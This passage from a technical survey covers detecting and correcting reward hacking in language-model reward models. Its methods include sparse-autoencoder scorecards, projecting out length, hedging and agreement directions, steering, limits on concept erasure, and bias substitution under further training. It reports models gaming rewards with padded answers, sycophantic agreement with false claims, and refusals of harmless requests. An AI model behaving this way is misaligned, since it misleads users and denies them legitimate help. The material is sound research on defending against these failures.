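$$r \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i \omega_i f_i, \qquad \omega_i = v \cdot d_i$$

Each term is one dictionary entry's contribution to the score, and Beigi and colleagues call the list of terms a scorecard. The terms add up to the score, but the formula is additive only in terms of the dictionary's entries, and a single entry can contain an interaction. For example, an entry for "agrees with a true claim" would already contain the interaction between agreement and truth.

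Beigi and colleagues computed the scorecard for the reward they inferred from a trained language model's behaviour. They added a training penalty for reconstruction errors that would change the score, to focus the dictionary on features that matter to the reward. For a model trained to write overlong answers, they flagged 22 entries as "hack" features. GPT-4o labelled these from examples, and the labels fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, they flagged 19 entries, including refusal templates, hedging and appeals to safety.

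Other papers apply sparse autoencoders to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an autoencoder built in, so that each score comes from a few features. The method in *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains an autoencoder on every layer of a reward model that scores reasoning, then looks for features that behave differently on hacked and normal steps.

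### Many dictionaries for one network

More than one combination of feature strengths can produce the same activations. For example, if three features are stored in two dimensions as directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions add up to zero, so increasing all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor the combination with the fewest active entries, but which combination that is depends on the entries in its dictionary.

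In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is a best dictionary, one whose entries are complete, leaving nothing out, and atomic, meaning that they don't break down into simpler ones. To test completeness, they moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for the language model GPT-2, which they call stitching. Some entries made the smaller dictionary's reconstructions worse because it already covered the same information. Others improved the reconstructions because the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary with 768 had nothing similar.

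Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are more likely to combine simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries and found that many could be broken down into simpler directions. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E, and several others. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones.

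A large autoencoder tends to learn a single entry for "blue square", even if the network stores colour and shape separately, because it is trained to use few active entries. Describing a blue square takes two entries in a dictionary of three colours and three shapes, but only one in a dictionary of all nine combinations.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). They counted an entry as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. Only 30% of entries were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings, so they were not just noise.

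Later work makes this less worrying for common features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a dictionary entry had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Entries that almost never reappeared were active less often, and deleting them hardly affected the reconstructions. Together, these unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every run but divided it along different axes, much as rotating the axes for correctness and length gave a second valid description earlier. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method makes dictionaries more consistent, so part of the variation between runs comes from how the autoencoders are trained.

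*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across runs. Rare features may matter more for reward hacking than for reconstruction, because reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of response common if it scores well.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Some disagreements between dictionaries affect what a correction does. Any text that mentions India also mentions somewhere in Asia. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that an autoencoder can therefore use one fewer active entry by having one entry for India and another for "Asia except India". The entry that seems to detect Asia then does not activate for India. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and describes a partial form in which the general entry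 activates only weakly.

For a reward model, let the general feature be "agrees with the user" and the specific one "agrees with a false claim". With $p$ for the general feature and $c$ for the specific one, the activations can be written as

$$x_p w_p + x_c w_c = (x_p + \lambda x_c)\,w_p + x_c\,(w_c - \lambda w_p)$$

for any number $\lambda$ that keeps the strengths from going negative. Suppose that both features have strength 1 when they are present, and that the reward model gives 1 point for agreement and another 0.5 if the claim is false. Agreeing with a true claim then scores 1 and agreeing with a false one scores 1.5. The table shows three dictionaries that reproduce these scores exactly.

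| Dictionary | "Agrees" on a false claim | "Agrees with a false claim" | Score for false agreement after deleting the specific entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ($\lambda = 0$) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Doubled ($\lambda = 1$) | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Absorbed ($\lambda = -1$) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Deleting the specific entry never changes the score for agreeing with a true claim, but its effect on false agreement depends on the dictionary. With the separate dictionary, false agreement loses only its extra half point. With the absorbed one, it loses its whole reward. With the doubled one, the deletion raises the reward for false agreement. Beigi and colleagues flag an entry only if its average contribution on hacked examples is positive, so their rule would never flag the specific entry in the doubled dictionary. It might flag "agrees" instead, and deleting that would also remove the reward for agreeing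 with true claims.

Absorption gives the best correction here, but it makes a general feature harder to delete. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines entries that detect a word's first letter and finds that absorption is spread over many specific entries, each accounting for only about 1% of the words that the general entry misses. If agreement were stored this way, a developer who deleted the entry labelled "agrees" would leave many narrower entries for agreement in place.

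### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that dictionaries vary because most are too small, and that a single correct one may still exist. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$, and that the features' directions differ enough for the features to be recovered. They also assume that all combinations of $K$ features occur, with sufficiently varied strengths.

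Under these assumptions, they prove that any dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ that describes all the activations exactly must be the original list, possibly reordered. No dictionary can describe them all exactly with fewer than $K$ features per input, and one with fewer than $M$ entries would need at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

According to another theorem, dictionaries too small to hold every feature should recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow, if the number of active entries is set correctly. Peng and colleagues tested the resulting predictions on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger size up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal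 component analysis, an older method, the figure was never above 15%.

The theory also predicts that absorption will disappear in large dictionaries. In one example, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for words beginning with "a". With 2,048 entries, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead, and with 131,072 the general entry reappeared alongside the specific ones.

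Peng and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that some features belong to the network and not to the autoencoder. It is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30% because Paulo and Belrose studied the internal layers of language models. Peng and colleagues did not, but they suggest internal layers as a natural next test.

Even if the theory holds there, its assumptions exclude some cases that matter for reward models. Features that always occur together cannot be separated, so a shortcut that accompanied every good answer in the data would look like part of quality. The assumption that all combinations of features occur also fails when a specific feature never occurs without its general one. For such pairs, Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can recover when each feature is active, but not its exact direction. The separate and doubled dictionaries in the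 table are active on the same responses, but the specific feature adds to the score in one and reduces it in the other.

### Useful without being unique

Most of these researchers do not dismiss sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Beigi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same behaviour, but say they need only one that explains it faithfully and supports stable corrections.

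Their results support this for detection. The "hack" sum ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the proxy reward and simple rules such as length. A different dictionary might do equally well, but that wouldn't make the detector less useful.

Corrections depend more on the choice of dictionary, as the table shows. A developer can test whether the choice matters in a particular case by training several autoencoders, deleting the flagged entries from each and comparing the remaining scores. If the scores agree, it does not matter that the entries differ. Beigi and colleagues' best correction worked on the behaviours they measured. The overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

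### Separate features with mixed uses

Separating a network's features, even into a unique dictionary, would not be enough to sort them into intended and unintended, because that also depends on what the designers want. Each feature would also have to be wanted in every context or in none.

Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how a clean separation can mislead. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for reasoning attempts that had earned high or low rewards. A small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups well, but those features mostly tracked whether the attempt was finished. Of the high-reward attempts, 99% had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. Length, the box and a properly closed reasoning section alone ranked a high-reward attempt above a low-reward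 one 70% of the time.

A solution must be complete to be what developers want, but a complete solution can still be wrong, so completeness doesn't fit on either side of the split between intended and unintended parts.

The entries that Beigi and colleagues flagged raise the same difficulty. Refusal templates are wanted for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, and caveats are padding in some answers but essential in others. GPT-4o labelled the entries using only text from hacked responses, so a label such as "unnecessary caveats" doesn't show that the entry is inactive when a caveat is needed.

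A finer feature, such as "agrees with a false claim", would be easier to classify as unintended because developers never want to reward it. But an autoencoder can recover this feature only if the reward model distinguishes true claims from false ones. On questions where it doesn't, its activations are the same for warranted and unwarranted agreement, so no autoencoder can separate the two.

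## Removing an unwanted direction from inside a model

A developer who already suspects a particular bias may only need to find one direction in the network's activations that represents the bias and delete that direction. This takes little compute and doesn't require retraining or a full list of the network's features. So far it has worked well for hedging and fairly well for length, but not for agreement with the user.

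### From the score to the activations

The simplest correction changes only the network's output. Huang and colleagues treat the score as a calibrated reward plus a length bias. They fit a smooth curve of score against length to a large set of scored responses. At each length, the fit gives most weight to responses of similar length and little weight to outliers. They then subtract the curve to get the corrected score. Besides the independence assumption, the method needs responses of nearly every length and a bias that changes slowly with length.

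On 33 reward models, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a fixed penalty per character, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average and lowered it by about 1 point in the worst case. It also reversed fewer choices in reward models that started with little length bias.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, intervene one step earlier, on the activations from which a reward model computes its score. They collect pairs of responses that differ in the suspected feature, such as long and short correct answers to the same question. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two groups, the difference-of-means direction is

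$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

Null-space projection then subtracts the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the projection removes that part entirely, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it removes half. To delete several directions at once, the team first makes them perpendicular to one another.

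Since the score is usually $v \cdot h$ plus a constant, the projection changes it to

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(v \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The projection therefore also subtracts an amount from the score, but the amount depends on the activations instead of a character count. At full strength, it makes the two groups' average scores equal, because their average activations differ only along $p$. That is appropriate for long and short versions of correct answers, which deserve about the same score. If one group is better, the projection still removes the difference in average scores.

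### Biases that mostly yield

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The length test used school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, then expanded the correct solution from about 170 words to about 480. A good reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is short or expanded. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, in percent.

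| Reward model | Short correct answer: before | After removal | Long correct answer: before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa scored long answers so highly that it seemed to be good at maths. After the projection removed the length direction, it did slightly worse than guessing on both versions. The four newer models, which their developers had trained on data selected to prevent a preference for long answers, often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The projection reduced this bias against long answers in all four, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B.

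Removing the direction found on maths problems also affected scores on other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer models, it stayed about the same or rose, in one case from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this as undoing an overcorrection. That fits the maths results, but these models already tended to score longer responses higher on this benchmark, and the correlation alone can't show whether those responses deserved higher scores.

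The projection worked most clearly on hedging. Originally, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a right answer reduced how often the reward models preferred it to a wrong answer by 23 percentage points on average. After the projection, hedging changed that rate by less than 4 points in every model. The projection removed an average preference for directness, but the remaining preference depended on whether the model could identify the right answer, as designers would want. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a right answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as right. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

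The projection reduced position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list of options, less consistently across models. On multiple-choice maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied across positions with a standard deviation of 28 points, which the projection reduced to 4. The standard deviation only fell from 11 to 8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and it didn't fall at all for Skywork-Llama-8B.

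These corrections reduce accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction, or several directions together, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues' statistical test only excludes losses of 5 points or more, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. However, the largest loss in any one model was about 2 points.

Removing a direction can change a reward model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Removing the position directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B left its accuracy at 85%, but reduced the average score gap between good and bad responses from 10.7 points to 6.9. Training a language model on the corrected scores with the same KL penalty would therefore push it less strongly towards good responses.

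Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction by having each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to the same prompt, without further training a language model on the corrected reward. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. With Huang and colleagues' calibration it was 0.12, even though that calibration had reduced the correlation across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04. This is probably because a curve fitted across prompts partly follows arbitrary differences in score between prompts, which don't affect which response to choose.

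The chosen responses improved only slightly. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. On open-ended prompts, the team found the length direction by comparing the longest and shortest responses without matching them for quality, so the projection would also remove any average difference in quality between them. Four of the five corrected models picked better responses by a length-adjusted measure, and the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked worse ones.

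### Removing a preference that was partly right

The results were worse when the unwanted preference was mixed with useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between the confidence level the model scored highest and whether the model could pick out the correct answer. A higher correlation means better calibration.

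Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, the best result of any model. But it lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.27 to 0.10 and Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Those two had been the best calibrated, so their preference for confident answers was partly justified. At half strength, AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation rose to 0.33 and Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation fell to 0.01. A developer would have to tune the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

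Agreement with the user was harder still. The team added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" to questions that a reward model could answer correctly without help. The reward models favoured the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and nearly 100% of the time when it was right.

Fein and colleagues then found a direction by comparing responses that agreed with the user's suggestion to those that didn't, and projected it out. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over four sets of questions. The wrong suggestions are for questions the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, and the right suggestions are for questions it had answered incorrectly.

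| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion: before | After removal | Accepts a right suggestion: before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

Every reward model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B did worst, losing 54 points of useful agreement and only 2 points of harmful agreement. On maths questions, it became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

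With hedging, subtracting the average preference had left a useful interaction behind, but here the activations contained much less of one. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1. The reward score is a weighted sum of the same activations, so it also contained little information for telling the two apart. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest classifier score and accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, and DeBERTa was last on both measures. These results are consistent with a connection between the two measures, but five models are too few to prove one.

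The team also classes a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to linear correction. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores correlated at 0.37 with how typical a response was of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for this classification is weaker, because removing one direction brought style detection close to chance in most of the reward models.

### Directions for true and false agreement

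Some language models internally distinguish sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where it repeats a true one. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using sums and simple facts that the models answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. For each behaviour, they found a difference-of-means direction by comparing responses that showed it with all other responses.

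In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, so the directions were nearly at right angles, and from layer 30 they moved partly back together. Four other models showed a similar pattern. Praise for the user had a separate direction at almost every depth.

This doesn't require a component devoted to sycophancy. Suppose that the activations contain one direction, $a$, for whether the response agrees with the user and another, $t$, at right angles to it, for whether the user's claim is true. With equal numbers of true and false agreements and disagreements, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to $a + t$ and the direction for sycophantic agreement to $a - t$. The cosine between them is

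$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}$$

This equals 0.99 when $t$ is 7% as long as $a$, and 0.07 when it is 93% as long. The two directions could therefore separate simply because later layers carry more information about whether the claim is true.

The example also shows that the choice of comparison matters. If $a$ and $t$ are equally long, projecting out $a - t$ removes sycophantic agreement and leaves genuine agreement unchanged. Comparing all agreement with all disagreement gives the direction $a$, and removing it weakens both kinds equally. Fein and colleagues made this second comparison. Projecting out $a - t$ might have worked better, but only if their reward models carried enough information about truth, and the classifier scores suggest that most didn't. Finding $a - t$ requires examples whose claims are labeled true or false, but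 applying the correction to new questions requires no further labels if the network can distinguish true claims from false ones there.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering, which means adding multiples of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed no other behaviour by more than about 1 point. Steering away from genuine agreement changed its rate by 8.7 points and also had little effect on the other behaviours.

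These figures are less conclusive than they seem. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the team could only raise sycophantic agreement and lower genuine agreement. A general push towards agreement would also have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its maximum. A general push towards disagreement would have lowered genuine agreement and left sycophantic agreement near zero.

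A harder test on questions about common misconceptions avoids most of this problem, since the model initially agreed with misinformation in 50% of its answers and with true claims in only 6%. In this test, steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For the genuine direction, the ratio was 2.9. So the behaviours can be partly separated on realistic questions, though much less cleanly than on simple sums.

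### Testing both sides of a question

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tests whether a correction leaves warranted agreement intact. A user states an opinion in one conversation and its opposite in another. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user. For factual topics, the test also records whether the model still agrees with true claims, such as that the Earth is round.

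Buchan applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a prompt asking the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. The steering direction was the average difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%, and agreement with well-established facts by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. Agreement with facts fell further in other measurements in the paper. The drop was 20% when averaged by topic category, and in a separate run with the same steering strength the model agreed with only 72% of the true statements.

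A standard evaluation tests only whether the model resists the user's wrong or arbitrary opinions, so it would have missed this side effect. The size of the side effect depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3% under the casual prompt, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral one. The neutral prompt alone had already reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%, with far less of this side effect than steering.

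Buchan also compared the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement. They occupied clearly different regions, with less overlap than random divisions of the same data, yet the steering direction extended about equally into both. Buchan concludes that the two kinds of agreement could be told apart from their activations but not steered separately, at least by this method. Part of the difference may reflect subject matter, though, because the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, while the factual ones included vaccines and the moon landing.

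Lowering the log-odds of a "yes" by the same amount on every question could produce the gap between 89% and 14%, so the gap doesn't show that the direction targets sycophancy. Suppose the log-odds are 3 on a matter of taste and 8 on a well-known fact. The model then says yes 95% of the time on the matter of taste and almost always on the fact. Lowering both log-odds by 5 reduces these rates to 12% and 95%. Buchan matched the starting rates, but that does not rule out a uniform effect, because rates close to 100% can be nearly equal even when the log-odds are far apart.

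The evidence comes from a single model. The same kind of steering barely worked on Mistral-7B, reducing sycophantic agreement from 96% to 85%, so Buchan couldn't test the side effects there.

Where the intervention is made also matters. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model drops a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" It compares steering a whole layer's output with steering a few attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Steering the heads reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 41% to 34% in Gemma-3-4B and from 52% to 25% in Llama-3.2-3B.

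Steering the heads raised accuracy after the challenge from 43% to 54% in Gemma and from 37% to 49% in Llama. This measure also counts wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, so the right answers that steering preserved outnumbered the useful corrections it prevented. Steering a layer's whole output raised accuracy to only 47% in Gemma and 39% in Llama. Just telling the model to stay truthful raised it to 48% in both, almost as much as steering the heads did in Llama.

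Developers can predict with little computation whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the average difference. A developer can check both conditions before changing the model.

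### Side effects on other behaviour

Testing for both kinds of agreement still misses effects on unrelated behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these for five steering methods on three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, to make fewer unsupported statements, or to show less demographic bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering many other behaviours and computed

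$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the behaviours that the team was not trying to change. Squaring means that improvements count as side effects along with losses.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were the most affected, worsening by up to 76%. Removing refusals also lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%, though the effect was negligible in one model. Steering against unsupported statements moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. A test of general ability alone would therefore miss most of the damage.

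The size of the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, and no method was best in every case. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any intervention that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Dropping this filter made steering more effective but often more than doubled the side effects. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the ones that needed correcting. This reduced side effects for refusal without making steering less effective, but it worked badly for demographic bias because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

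Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as one possible cause but did not test it. Their results also don't show what happens inside reward models, whose only output is a score. In either case, a developer has to measure the side effects of each correction, since results from another model or method predict them poorly.

### Limits on erasure

Better methods might avoid many of these costs, but some are unavoidable when the unwanted concept and the wanted information are statistically dependent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the limit in terms of information. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information, $I$, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Let $X$ be the original representation, $A$ the concept to erase, and $Z$ the erased representation, which a function computes from $X$ alone. If $Z$ reveals nothing about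 $A$, then

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A)$$

If $Z$ reveals nothing about the concept $A$, it can keep at most $H(X \mid A)$ bits of the information in $X$, which is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $A$ is known. If $Z$ keeps $u > H(X \mid A)$ bits, it reveals at least $u - H(X \mid A)$ bits about the concept. The best possible method reveals at most $u\,I(A;X)/H(X)$ bits.

These results assume that the number of possible representations is finite and larger than the number of concept values, and that each representation belongs to only one value. Under these assumptions, the smallest possible loss from perfect erasure is $H(A)$, which is at most one bit for a yes/no concept. A method may not be able to reach this minimum on real data.

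One bit is a tiny part of what a long response contains, but a correct judgement may depend on it. Let $W$ be the judgement the designers want. The same reasoning gives $I(Z;W) \le H(W \mid A)$, so if a representation fully determined $W$ before $A$ was erased, the erasure removes at least $I(W;A)$ bits of information about $W$. For example, suppose that half of all responses agree with the user, and that users are right 80% of the time whether or not the response agrees with them. Whether a response is correct then carries one bit of information, and erasing agreement destroys at least 0.28 of that bit.

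If users are right only half the time, agreement alone doesn't predict correctness, so an ideal method could erase whether a response agrees with the user without losing any information about whether it is correct. Projection can't do this if the network stores agreement and the truth of the claim as separate directions. Removing the agreement direction leaves the truth of the claim, which doesn't show whether the response was correct unless one also knows whether it agreed. The loss on balanced data therefore comes from the method, but when users are usually right, any method that completely erases agreement must lose some information about correctness.

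Correcting a reward requires less than erasing a concept, because the score only has to stop depending on the concept in the wrong way. Linear projection often fails to erase the concept, since a nonlinear classifier can still recover it from what remains.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to prevent that recovery. They train one network to produce an erased representation $Z$ and another to rebuild the original from $Z$ together with the concept $C$, while penalising any statistical dependence between $Z$ and $C$. Suppose that a concept $C$ and some other content $U$ completely determine each representation, that different combinations give different representations, and that $U$ and $C$ are independent. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and $Z$ is independent of $C$, then

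$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) = H(U)$$

The erased representation then keeps all the other content and nothing about the concept. The theorem describes an ideal result and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if $U$ and $C$ are dependent, some of the content to be kept reveals the concept, so it is impossible to erase the concept completely and keep all the other content. In their simulations, a small dependence caused only a small loss. The method could therefore help with a shortcut that is nearly unrelated to quality, but the theorem doesn't cover length or agreement when they predict quality.

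Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove an impossibility theorem for models that generate images from text. They consider removing a concept such as "horse" while keeping related ones such as "donkey". The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. If the edited model shows the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, then

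$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\gamma$ bounds the average distance that the edit moves the activations for other concepts. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the probability of showing a concept can change as the activations move. The theorem assumes that such a constant exists and that successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. If there is any overlap, perfect erasure with no disturbance to other concepts is impossible.

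The bound applies only to erasure that works for every prompt. It sets a minimum for how much the activations move, but doesn't measure how much worse the pictures become. Wang and colleagues measured that damage for thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. None both erased the target thoroughly and preserved related concepts well. STEREO removed the target from 99.8% of direct requests, but scored only 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts. SEOT scored 85 for preservation, but the target still appeared in about a quarter of pictures when a prompt hinted at it without naming it. STEREO's preservation score was 32 for "castle", where the estimated overlap was 0.27, but only 2 for "dog", where the overlap was 0.89.

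## What happens when training continues on a corrected reward

Developers correct a reward model so they can train a language model on it, and the trained model will write different responses from the ones they used to test the correction. Lamparth and colleagues call the fixed test responses the audit distribution and the trained model's responses the policy-induced distribution. They argue that a correction can pass every test on the audit distribution and still lead the trained model to exploit a different shortcut, a problem they call bias substitution.

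### A test that every correction passes

The analysis starts from a list of measurable features, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and stated confidence. The linear reliance of a proxy reward $\tilde R$ on these features is the set of coefficients in the best linear fit of the score on the audit distribution $\mu$:

$$g(\tilde R;\mu) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi \tilde R]$$

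Here $\Phi$ is the column of features. This is ordinary regression, so $g_i$ is how much the fitted score rises for each unit of feature $i$ when the other listed features stay fixed. The correction subtracts the fitted contribution of one feature:

$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Refitting the corrected score on the same responses gives feature $i$ a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A developer who checks the correction this way will always find that it worked and changed nothing else.

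The result can differ on other responses, because the coefficients depend on the proxy, the feature list and the responses together. In the length table, the average effect of length was 0.6 when half the answers were right and 0.28 when nine in ten were right. If a developer subtracts 0.6 and the trained model then gets nine in ten answers right, the corrected score's reliance on length is −0.32 for those responses, so it penalises length. If the model gets only one in ten right, the reliance is +0.32, so the corrected score still rewards length.

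The relation between length and score is also curved in real reward models. Zhao and colleagues criticise linear corrections for missing this, and Lamparth and colleagues cite their finding that the curve flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A coefficient fitted to short answers would therefore be too large for long ones.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite measurements by Park and colleagues (2024) on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, though the trained model's probabilities still imply a reward. That reward correlated only weakly with length on the training comparisons, but substantially on the model's own responses. Even with a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the implied reward's variance on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

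The fitted coefficient can have the wrong sign. In an example by Lamparth and colleagues, the score contains both length and its square, with length measured from the starting model's average. The coefficient on length is 1 if the audit responses have that average length, but −1.4 if they average 1.5 standard deviations below it, because among very short responses the shortest score highest. Subtracting a length term with this negative coefficient adds a reward for length.

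### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two models that start out the same and train with the same KL penalty, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the changes in average true reward and in the average of each spurious feature other than the corrected one.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changed |
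|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

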